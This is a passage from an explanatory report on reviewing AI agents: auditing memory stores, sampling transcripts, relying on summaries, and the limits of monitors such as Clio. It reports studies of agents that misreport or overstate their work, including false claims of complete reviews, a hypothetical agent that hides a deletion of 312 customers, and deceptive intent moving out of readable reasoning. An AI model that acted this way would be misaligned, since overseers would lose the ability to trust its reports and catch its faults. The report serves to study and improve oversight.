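Stores of this size already exist. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who use coding agents. One had opened the memory that Codex had built up and found over a thousand lines. The table's 471 entries are the average for the largest memory system that Ma and colleagues tested, after just 31 short tasks for one user. Reading such a store once would take about five and a half hours at the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, and it was too long for the AI auditor to take in at once. Another system's memories of the same tasks would take about half an hour to read, so the length of a store can depend as much on the memory system as on the amount of work.

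In practice, reviewers read through the store and hope to remember an earlier entry when a later one contradicts it, rather than comparing entries two at a time. That may work for 50 entries but probably not for 1,000.

Dividing the store by topic reduces the work. A thousand entries in 20 groups of 50 make 24,500 pairs within groups, about 5% of the total, but the reviewer then misses contradictions between groups. Software can search for entries with similar wording, but it can miss contradictions such as "never deploy on Fridays" and "the weekly release goes out at the end of the working week", which have few words in common. Some contradictions involve three entries, such as "Dana must approve every payment", "payments go out on Mondays" and "Dana does not work on Mondays". Any two of these are compatible, so the reviewer would have to check sets of three, and 100 entries make 161,700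 of them.

Reviewers may also disagree about how two entries relate. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion agent that they had run for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. Two members of the research team independently read 100 pairs of notes that Lita had written about itself, and judged whether the second note added anything to the first. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but they both marked only nine of the same pairs, about as many as expected by chance. Contradictions between plain facts are probably easier to judge than redundancy between an agent's notes about itself. Still, a company that asks reviewers to tidy an agent's memory should check whether two of them would make the same changes.

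### What stays hidden

Lita's users could list everything it currently remembered about them, but not what it had discarded. It had written 402 observations about its users' habits and kept 106, so 73.6% had disappeared without anyone seeing. Lita was supposed to merge repeated observations and give them more weight, but it never did because the software looked for shared words by splitting the text at spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces. All observations therefore had equal weight, and new ones replaced the oldest. Lita kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the quietest.

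Users rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale. Four months before the audit uncovered the fault, one of the developers had worked with copies of Lita's notes about itself, which also had it. Reading a memory store's contents can't reveal this kind of failure, but a log of changes would have shown hundreds of additions and no merges.

Commercial products can hide retained memories as well as discarded ones. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika about 83 personal details for each of two fictional people, then deleted the chat history so that only persistent memory remained. They compared the details visible in the memory settings with those each agent revealed when asked about every detail in turn. On average, the share of details visible in the settings was 21 percentage points lower than the share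 the agents revealed. The gap was zero for Claude, 31 points for ChatGPT and 35 for Copilot, which showed users no memories.

Asking an agent what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for reviewing its memory, although seven of the 12 developers in the MemoSync interviews had done so. In Jarin and colleagues' tests, general questions such as "What do you remember about me?" produced 19 points fewer details than specific ones. In one case, Copilot denied storing a birth date, then disclosed it when prompted differently.

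Deletion was incomplete too. The researchers deleted all memories and chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. Every agent still revealed some details, in 2% of responses for Claude and 18% for ChatGPT. The researchers chose unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely, but their sample was small, with only two fictional people using free accounts.

Deleted or corrected entries can survive in some of the open-source agents that Feng and colleagues inspected. Two agents keep outdated facts alongside the current ones, and a third marks entries as deleted but keeps them until a retention period ends. Miru, a companion app, records how users respond when it contacts them, including refusals, in its notes on the relationship. The researchers found no code that shows those notes to the user.

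### Review designs and what they cost

All 12 developers in the MemoSync interviews wanted agents to ask before writing to memory. But none maintained an agent's memory continuously, and ten usually checked it only after something went wrong. Memory review therefore has to be designed for people who are mostly paying attention to something else.

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync for this purpose and tested it on 132 people, who spent about two hours building two small web applications with a coding agent. A third of them used MemoSync, in which people approve new entries and changes, see which entries the agent is about to use, and are told afterwards whether it followed them. Another third had automatic memory, and the rest shared an editable text file with the agent.

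Participants then rated how closely each stored entry matched what they had wanted stored. The average match was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the text file. When an entry also had to apply in the right place, such as one project rather than all of them, MemoSync still beat the text file by 69% to 50%, but its lead over automatic memory was not statistically significant. The MemoSync group also produced better applications and reported no higher workload, even though it did more checking.

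These results are promising, but they don't give a hit rate. People rated entries they had approved themselves, and the score ignored information they wanted that never reached the store. Nobody planted false entries to see who would catch them. The stores were also new, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would treat the thousandth entry. Nine developers later used MemoSync on their own projects and fitted the checks into their normal work, but only for a week.

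The test can't show which feature helped, because every MemoSync user had all of them. The work each feature requires is easier to separate. Suppose a store has 1,000 entries, and each week an agent adds or changes 20 entries and carries out 50 tasks, retrieving five entries for each task.

| Review design | Entries to read each week | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole store | 1,000 | Developers in the interviews rarely did this |
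| Approve each entry or change when the agent writes it | 20 | Part of the MemoSync test |
| Read a weekly list of changes | 20 | MemoSync tested lists before each task, not weekly |
| Check each change against the source conversation | 20, plus the conversations | Tested on agents, not on reviewers |
| Renew entries that expire after 90 days | About 78 | No user test |
| See the entries before the agent uses them | 250 | Part of the MemoSync test |

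Approval comes at a good time, because the user still remembers the conversation. In the ChatGPT conversations that produced memories, about one message in 11 would have led to an approval request. That may be tolerable, although repeated approvals are tiring. Some memory systems would need far more approvals. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the system with the largest stores wrote at least 15 entries per task, averaging about 170 words each. A user would have spent more than ten minutes approving them after a task that took two or three exchanges. Approval also can't catch an entry that becomes false after the user approves it.

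A list of changes doesn't interrupt anyone, and its length depends on how much has changed rather than on the size of the store. But any new entry might contradict any old one. Checking 20 new entries against 1,000 old ones means comparing 20,000 pairs, so software has to pick out the likely conflicts, and the reviewer will see only those. The list should also include whatever the system has merged or discarded. Including these would probably have exposed Lita's fault within days.

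Links to the source conversation would help most with ignored suggestions, where the entry looks fine and only the conversation shows the problem. Chen and colleagues built a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, under what limits, and the supporting dialogue. They combined it with automatic checks before important actions. With one memory system, the agents' rate of unauthorized actions fell from 30% to 9% with one model and from 44% to 8% with another. This shows that the information is useful to software, but a person might need a minute to read the passage behind each entry, or 20 minutes for 20 entries. That is about three times as long as 40 comparisons would take at the earlier table's ten seconds a pair. The link is also useless if the user has deleted the conversation.

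Expiry dates require no attention from the user if entries disappear automatically. GAIA, an assistant that Feng and colleagues inspected, lets temporary facts expire. Ombre Brain, a memory component, archives entries as they fade, unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. Rules like these can remove something the user wanted to keep, such as an allergy mentioned once. Asking the user to renew each entry avoids this, but if 1,000 entries each expire after 90 days, the user gets about 11 requests a day. A larger store produces more requests, and they continue even if the agent learns nothing new.

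Showing the user entries before the agent uses them takes more attention than any other design in the table except reading everything, but it is the only design that shows the entries in the combination the agent is about to act on. MemoSync lists the entries before each turn with a note on how the agent expects to use them, and the user can remove some or add others. This suits a developer at the keyboard. When an agent works overnight, no one is there to review the entries, but the agent can log what it retrieved at each step so that someone investigating a mistake can see which entry contributed to it.

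### Memory that is not text

All of these designs rely on memory being stored as readable entries. A system can also store what it learns in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and then there is no entry to approve, date or delete. Removing the information requires retraining or editing the model, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

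A reviewer can test such a memory only through the agent's behaviour, as Jarin and colleagues did with the commercial products. Collecting the data took them about 400 hours of automated conversation for two fictional people and five agents, and they already knew which details to ask about.

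## Reading a sample of the records

When a company's agents produce more transcripts than its reviewers can read, the company may ask the reviewers to read a random sample. A sample can give a good estimate of how often agents go wrong, even among millions of transcripts, but it is much worse at finding a single transcript in which an agent emptied a bank account.

### The chance of catching at least one fault

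Suppose reviewers read a random share s of the records (the coverage) and notice a share h of the faults in them (the hit rate). They catch any given faulty record with probability sh and miss it with probability 1 − sh. If k records are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is 1 − sh multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − sh)^k

The table shows the results for a 1% sample.

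| Faulty records | Perfect reader | Reader who notices 70% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |

A 1% sample will probably reveal a fault that an agent repeats hundreds of times, but probably not one it repeats ten times. Even with 300 faulty records, a reviewer who catches every fault in the sample would find only about three. That may be enough, because someone who has seen one example can search the logs for others like it.

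The formula is accurate only if a reviewer who misses one fault is no more likely to miss the next. But a reviewer who doesn't know that agents must not rename their accounts will probably overlook every renaming in the sample, so the 88% is optimistic.

### Why growth in volume hurts only some uses of a sample

Suppose a team reads 1,000 random records a month, and 2% of all records are faulty. The sample will contain about 20 faulty records, and the 95% margin of error on the estimated fault rate is:

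margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the fault rate and n is the number of records in the sample. The margin is about 0.9 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a sample of 1,000 estimates the fault rate about as well for 10 million records as for 100,000.

Fewer readings are often enough. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a fault rate below 10% to within five percentage points.

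However, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one particular record is 1% when there are 100,000 records and 0.01% when there are 10 million. If faults stay equally common as volume grows, k rises as fast as s falls, and the chance of catching at least one hardly changes. With a single serious event, k stays at one, so the chance of catching it falls with s. To keep a 10% chance, the team has to read 10% of the records. As volume grows, a company that reads a fixed number of transcripts each month could keep reporting accurate fault rates while its chance of noticing a one-off disaster falls almost to zero.

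### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no faults in 3,000 random records, the true fault rate may still be above zero. With a fault rate of p, the chance of a clean sample of n records is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. If a sample of 3,000 records contains no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.1%, which still allows up to 10,000 faulty records in 10 million.

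Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require reading 30,000 records without finding a fault, and as many as 1,000 records could still be faulty. A 19,000-token transcript takes an hour to read. If every transcript took that long, one reviewer working six hours a day would need 500 days to read even the first 3,000.

An imperfect reader raises the limit to 3/(nh), where n is the number of records read and h is the share of faults the reader notices, because some of the records that looked clean may not have been. A reader who notices 70% of faults raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.14%, or about 14,300 faulty records in 10 million, and one who notices half doubles it to 0.2%. Mohl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to transcripts. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, they need about 60 clean readings from a perfect reader, 75 from one who notices 80% of faults and 120 from one who notices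 half. These figures assume that someone double-checks every apparent fault, so that false alarms don't count.

The hit rate is an estimate. The reviewer who flagged 35 of 50 planted faults might have a true hit rate as low as 56%, which would put the limit at 0.18%. If the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of fault, the hit rate for that kind is zero and the sample sets no limit on how common it is.

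Vets have a similar problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review the methods behind such declarations and explain that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead assume that the infection, if present, would affect at least a certain low percentage of animals, called the "design prevalence", and calculate how likely their survey was to detect it at that rate. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies this method to 1,248 samples from animals in Thailand. If 0.5% of the animals had the virus, the chance of at least one positive sample would be 99.8%, but at 0.1% it would be 71%.

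A design prevalence makes sense for infections because they spread. Some agent faults are similar because a weakness in a model can show up in thousands of runs. But an agent can also do something disastrous only once, and ruling that out would mean ruling out a rate of one in 10 million.

### Choosing which records to read

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the company divides the records into groups and draws a random sample from each. In a risk-weighted sample, records that look more dangerous have a higher chance of selection.

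Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 records involve payments or permissions. If 4% of these risky records and 0.1% of the rest are faulty, there are 295 faulty records in total. The table compares five ways to choose 1,000 records for a reader who judges every record correctly. The standard error is how far an estimate of that total from the sample is typically off.

| Sample | Risky records read | Other records read | Faults found on average | Standard error of estimated total |
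|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 50 | About 950 | 3 | 171 |
| Stratified, in proportion | 50 | 950 | 3 | 169 |
| Moderately risk-weighted | 250 | 750 | 11 | 125 |
| Heavily risk-weighted | 500 | 500 | 20.5 | 140 |
| Risky records only | 1,000 | 0 | 40 | No estimate possible |

Stratifying the sample in proportion to group size hardly improves precision in this example. According to Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, stratifying makes an estimate more precise when the variation within groups is small compared with the variation between them. Here the groups don't differ enough, because nearly all the records in both are faultless.

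The heavily risk-weighted sample finds about seven times as many faults as the random one, but 2% of its records are faulty, compared with 0.3% of all records. To correct for this, the reader counts each record as many times as the number of records it represents. The reader chose 500 of 5,000 risky records, so each represents 10. Each of the others represents 190. On average, this gives the right total:

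estimated faulty records = (20 × 10) + (0.5 × 190) = 295

An actual sample contains a whole number of faults, so with 20 faults among the risky records, the estimate is 200 if the reader finds none among the others and 390 if the reader finds one. The heavily weighted sample therefore gives a less precise estimate than the moderately weighted one, even though it finds more faults. Reading only risky records finds the most faults, but misses the almost one-third that are in the other 95,000 records. The correction works only if every record has some chance of selection and the reader knows that chance.

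The correction can change a result greatly. Mohl and colleagues had people check transcripts that AI scanners had flagged and others that the scanners had passed. In one set, people confirmed 20 faults, of which one scanner had flagged 14, an apparent hit rate of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, because the six missed faults came from the much larger group of unflagged transcripts and each represented many more faults. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on so few faults, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 51%.

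Allocating human reviews better saves some reading, but not enough to keep up with tenfold growth. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that concentrating reviews on the records where an AI judge predicts human ratings poorly reduces the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%.

A company can also keep separate samples for separate purposes. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from long conversations, uses a proportional sample of 1,227 messages to calculate rates. Only 40 of its usable messages require memory, so the test has a second sample of 364 messages that all require it, and never combines the two to calculate a rate. A company could use a small random sample to estimate its fault rate and a risk-weighted one to find faults. The random sample might also find faults in records nobody had thought risky.

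Someone still has to decide which records look risky. Financial auditors often make a transaction's chance of selection proportional to its value, so a $100,000 payment is 100 times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one. For agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs with error messages, runs that came close to a length limit and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Any risk score may be wrong, so *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) first divides records into groups and then weights them by risk within each group, which reduces the harm from an unreliable score.

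Software can also pick out unusual behaviour before anyone has defined what counts as a fault. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares the actions of different groups of agents and directs reviewers to those that are unusually common in one group. In one test, 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour. Someone reading at random would reach the first example at about the 91st action, while someone following the tool's order would reach it at the fourth on average. The tool also uncovered a previously unknown flaw in a coding test that let agents copy the answers from the project's history.

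Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not stand out, and that their tool has less advantage when misbehaviour is equally common in every group. The tool is therefore most useful for recurring faults. Random sampling would eventually find many of those too, but neither method reliably catches a one-off event.

### Faults spread over several passages or sessions

To get through more transcripts, a reviewer might read only parts of some. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends reading some in full and, for others, only the start and end or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

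A reviewer who reads only a sample of the records can miss a fault that is visible only when two distant passages are compared. Mohl and colleagues describe a coding agent that was supposed to work out how to fix a bug. At message 69 it opened the official fix in the project's history, and by message 86 it had copied that fix, including the explanatory comment. A reviewer who read only message 86 and the five messages before it would see a good fix with a helpful comment, but would not see that the agent had opened the official fix.

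If a reviewer reads a random 10% of passages, the chance of reading both halves of such a fault is about 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the fault involves three passages, the chance is 0.1%. The same applies to an agent that gives itself access to a payment system in one session and uses it in another. The FBI's reviewers read all 18 of the Fort Hood messages and still didn't connect them. Reviewers who had read only two or three at random would have been even less likely to do so.

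The remedy is to sample larger units, such as whole transcripts or everything one agent did in a month. A 10% sample of agents has a 10% chance of including the whole pattern. The disadvantage is that sessions from the same agent tend to resemble one another, so each extra session adds less information about the overall fault rate. Stevenson gives a formula for this loss, called the design effect:

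design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

b is the number of sessions from each agent, and ρ measures how alike those sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than any other sessions) to 1 (identical). Suppose reviewers read 20 sessions from each of 50 agents, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 4.8, so the 1,000 sessions estimate the fault rate only about as precisely as 208 sessions chosen independently. A company that wants both an accurate fault rate and a chance of seeing longer patterns will probably need two samples here too.

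### Checking the discarded pile

Reviewers who rely on a search or a monitor to find suspicious records usually never see the rest, so they can badly overestimate how much they have found. In Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), the study that the Webster Commission cited, lawyers thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%.

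The two lawyers were defending a company and made 51 requests for information. Paralegals revised each search until the lawyer was satisfied with it. For each of the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the search found between 3% and 79% of the relevant documents.

On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, which gave them some reason to be satisfied. But this figure measures precision, so they couldn't tell from it how many relevant documents the search had missed. A reviewer whose monitor flags mostly real faults could likewise wrongly assume that it misses few.

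To find the relevant documents that the search had missed, Blair and Maron gave the lawyers random samples of unretrieved documents, without telling them that the search had not retrieved these. For most requests, fewer than 2% of all documents were relevant, so a manageable sample of the whole collection would have contained too few relevant ones. Blair and Maron therefore sampled only the parts most likely to contain relevant documents. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere, so the true share found may have been even lower than 20%.

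In legal review, "elusion" is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

Many faults can remain even when the elusion rate is low. Suppose a monitor has found 1,000 real faults and left a million transcripts unflagged. A reader who makes no mistakes checks 2,399 of the unflagged transcripts and finds no faults. By the rule of three, up to 0.125% of the unflagged transcripts, or 1,250, could still be faulty, so the monitor may have missed more than half of the faults. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can estimate the share of relevant documents found.

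The check is still worth doing, because it would almost certainly reveal a monitor that performed as badly as the lawyers' searches. If the monitor had found only 20% of the faults, the unflagged transcripts would contain the 4,000 it missed, and about ten of those would be in the sample.

### Whether audits deter

Sampling might also prevent faults if the prospect of a check makes people behave better. Someone deciding whether to cheat would compare the gain with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If reviewers read 1% of records and notice 70% of the faults in them, the penalty has to be more than about 143 times the gain to deter cheating.

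*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), the best-known experiment on this, studied road-building projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to measure the materials, and the researchers checked local prices and wages to estimate what each road had really cost.

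In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference is borderline statistically significant for the roads alone, but clearer when the measure includes related structures such as culverts. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

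Auditors read out their findings at a public village meeting, and the threat of an audit had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Prosecution was unlikely because most findings concerned procedure, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Project officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of raising a sample from 1% to 5%.

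Audits may not deter AI agents in the same way. Many of their faults are mistakes, which no threat can deter. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" may have been confused rather than dishonest. Audits could deter deliberate misbehaviour only if the agent knew about them, expected a penalty and cared about it. An agent does not stand for election, and it may start each session with no memory of what happened after the last one. Olken's results give little reason to expect agents to change their behaviour if a company tells them that people read 1% of their transcripts.

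Developers can instead train a model not to repeat the faults that reviewers find. But the model may learn to avoid only what reviewers notice, much as the village officials may have turned to hiring relatives. Zhong and colleagues cite OpenAI research that found that suppressing "bad thoughts" in a model's chain of thought may move deceptive intent out of the readable text without removing it.

Audits may still discourage carelessness among the people who supervise agents. A developer who knows that a colleague will recheck some of their approvals has a reason to read the requests more carefully.

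Sampling also has an advantage with AI that it lacked in the villages, because copies of the same model share many weaknesses. Finding theft in one village does nothing to fix the accounts of the next, but a single faulty transcript in a sample may be enough for a developer to prevent the same fault in thousands of later runs.

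## Reading summaries in place of the records

A random sample leaves most transcripts unread. Reviewers who read summaries instead can learn something about every transcript, but they can catch only the faults that the summaries retain. The earlier formula therefore needs another term:

chance that review catches a fault = coverage × share of faults retained × hit rate

A reviewer who needs an hour to read a 19,000-token transcript gets through six in a six-hour day. A 300-token summary takes just under a minute, so the same reviewer could read about 380 of them. Suppose a company's agents produce 380 transcripts a day and the reviewer notices 70% of the faults in what they read. They would catch about 1% of all faults by reading six full transcripts, and 21% by reading every summary if the summaries retain only 30% of the faults. The reviewer catches more by reading summaries unless the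 summaries omit more than 98% of the faults.

However, a model that writes summaries tends to omit the same kinds of faults each time. If it never mentions deleted records, reviewers won't find a deletion by reading more summaries. A random sample of full transcripts will eventually include one, so a company that relies on summaries still needs to review a small sample of transcripts.

### Who writes the summary

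Developers usually read the agent's final message, in which it reports what it did. This requires nothing extra, but the reviewer then depends on the system under review for an account of its work.

A company can instead have a separate model summarize the transcript, with instructions to include events such as every deletion and payment. The company then has to pay for a model to read the whole transcript again. The separate model reads the agent's claims along with the tool results, so it may repeat a false claim without checking it.

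To make a layered summary of many transcripts, a model summarises each one, then summarises groups of those summaries to find patterns, such as a fault that has appeared in 3,000 runs since Tuesday. Each layer can lose details, as happens when an assistant merges memory entries.

### Two hundred steps in five sentences

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent takes 200 steps. It reads files in 90 of them, edits code in 45 and runs commands and tests in 64. In the remaining one, step 143, it deletes 312 customers. They had no email address, so the new database rejected them and the import kept failing. The agent then reports:

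> I moved the customer records to the new database. I updated 14 files that relied on the old one. I fixed three errors that had stopped the import. All 62 tests pass. The new database is ready to use.

The deletion was one of the three fixes. Each sentence in the summary is more or less defensible, but none gives the reader a reason to look at step 143. That step is 0.5% of the transcript, so a summary that covers each kind of work in proportion to its length will leave it out. The agent would have to recognise that the step matters more than the other 199 steps to include it, and it would not recognise this if it mistook the 312 customers for junk data.

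Omission is only one way in which a summary of this run could mislead.

| Error | In the summary | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about a deletion | The agent deleted 312 customers |
| False statement | "All 62 tests pass" | Two tests failed in the last run |
| Overgeneralization | "Every record transferred correctly" | The agent checked 20 records |
| Favourable account of failure | "Cleaned up 312 invalid records" | The import failed on real customers, so the agent deleted them |

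A reader can check the claims about tests and transferred records because each refers to something they can look for in the transcript. The favourable account at least mentions the 312 records, so a careful reader may ask what made them invalid. If a summary left them out, the reader would have to count the customers before and after the move, which few people would do unless they already suspected that some were missing.

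### How often agents misreport their work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much coding agents leave out of their final reports by comparing those reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the claims in a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

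This figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%. Many of the missing actions were presumably routine, such as opening a file. A more worrying result is that reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not developers later had to change the agent's code. The difference was 1.6 percentage points, so a reviewer can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the code will need changes.

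Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for omissions that clearly matter. The earlier figures on agents that skipped files they had been told to review come from this study. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 53% of the runs where the agent left a file unopened, it falsely claimed a complete review. It admitted the gap in 20% and didn't mention it in the rest.

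The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5's reports on incomplete runs always mentioned its coverage, but 59% falsely stated that it had read everything. Only 10% of Grok-4.6's reports on incomplete runs included that false statement, but 66% didn't mention the gap. A company that counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as far more honest, even though its reports were misleading more often overall.

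These reports also concealed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

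For everyday work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the transcripts. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%. (The sessions come from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

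Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them. In 69% of cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the successful health check belonged to the previous version. Both agents had done real work, but their evidence of success, though real, didn't support what they reported. The sample includes only claims that users noticed, so the mix may be different among claims that nobody challenged.

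Summaries that describe failures favourably are harder to count. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, the model Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as validated, with every citation resolving, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Reviewers could therefore save time by believing admissions of failure and checking claims of success. But with only 21 admissions, up to 14% could still be wrong by the rule of three.

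Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a subtler distortion in agents' reports. The reports tended to match what agents had done when they followed their original plan, but the further agents departed from it, the more their reports resembled the abandoned plan. The comparison is crude because it reduces everything to six types of action. Still, it suggests that a reader who checks a report against the plan could be falsely reassured.

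Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because graders may reward a report that looks successful over one that admits a gap, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to correct one model's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

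### Clio and hierarchical summarization

Anthropic has described two systems that summarise large numbers of conversations. *Clio* (2024) presents the older one, which looks for patterns in how people use Claude while protecting users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which investigates how someone might extract private information from Clio's output, describes Clio's stages. A model first extracts short descriptions called facets from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations, discards small groups (those with fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and summarises the rest. Another model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. Clio can also arrange the groups into a hierarchy, so that a reader can move from broad topics to narrower ones.

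Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also removes rare events. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio might show that thousands of agents have started renaming accounts, but not that one of them emptied a bank account. A facet about the user's request also wouldn't show what the agent did in response.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described a system that looks more closely at individual users. Anthropic had recently given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and some misuse is visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button could be part of a website test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

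A model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the types of use and possible harms, with citations to typical interactions. The model also rates how harmful the activity is, and Anthropic uses the rating to decide what people review. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model chose the citations.

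The system found problems that nobody had told it to look for, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. But if a summary makes harmful activity look harmless, the reviewer has no reason to open the underlying interactions, so reading them mostly catches false alarms.

Anthropic staff also compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine whether there was harm. These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but they don't measure what share of harmful acts the summaries retain. If one interaction in 1,000 is harmful and the summaries always leave out the harm, 99.9% of them can still be complete. The staff included simulated attacks, which makes such a total failure unlikely, but the published percentages don't separate the attacks from ordinary use.

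Errors can also accumulate between layers. A layered summary could help a reviewer connect events from different sessions, such as when an agent gives itself access to a payment system and uses it later. But if each event has an independent 50% chance of being kept in the first layer, both are kept only 25% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues found a similar weakness when they required agents to divide a review among subagents and combine the findings. The agents opened more files, but when a review was still incomplete, 83–100% of the reports misled the reader, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

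*Clio* sets out a plan to adopt newer Claude models as they appear. By early 2025, Anthropic was also extending its other system, hierarchical summarization, to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Linking a summary to its evidence

A second model can make summaries safer by checking every claim against the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a detector that flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims in agents' reports, and 91% of its flags were correct. But this kind of check covers only what the agent claimed, so it would not find the 312 deleted customers. To find what the agent left out, a model has to search the record itself for important decisions and show the reader where they are.

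In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues published a benchmark for this, AgentMonBench, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* It has three tests, each with 100 examples from software engineering.

In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted a few requirements from each program's specification, such as how to score unanswered questions. The monitor has to find the behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covers. In SilentSwap, they left the specification unchanged but altered five behaviours in each program without making any existing test fail. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept similar answers. The monitor has to find all five changes.

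FeedbackTrace comes closest to the task of reading transcripts. It uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision the agent should have raised with the user, and cite one or two passages as evidence.

Sun and colleagues also propose organising the evidence in an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a coding session, software first divides the record into units. Each paragraph of the agent's replies is a unit, and so is each tool call with its result. It then groups the units into "behaviours", which connect what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent said about it. Finally, it groups the behaviours by task and links tasks that refer to one another. For program code, a behaviour instead connects a condition, an operation and its result, and the links follow function calls and data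 flow.

Fixed rules do all of this without a language model, and every unit keeps its original text and location. In the database example, the command that deleted the 312 customers would ideally appear beside the request to move the records and the sentence about fixing three errors. The mismatch should be easier to notice there than at step 143.

The table gives scores for three of the eight monitors, without the graph and then with it. A perfect score is 1.

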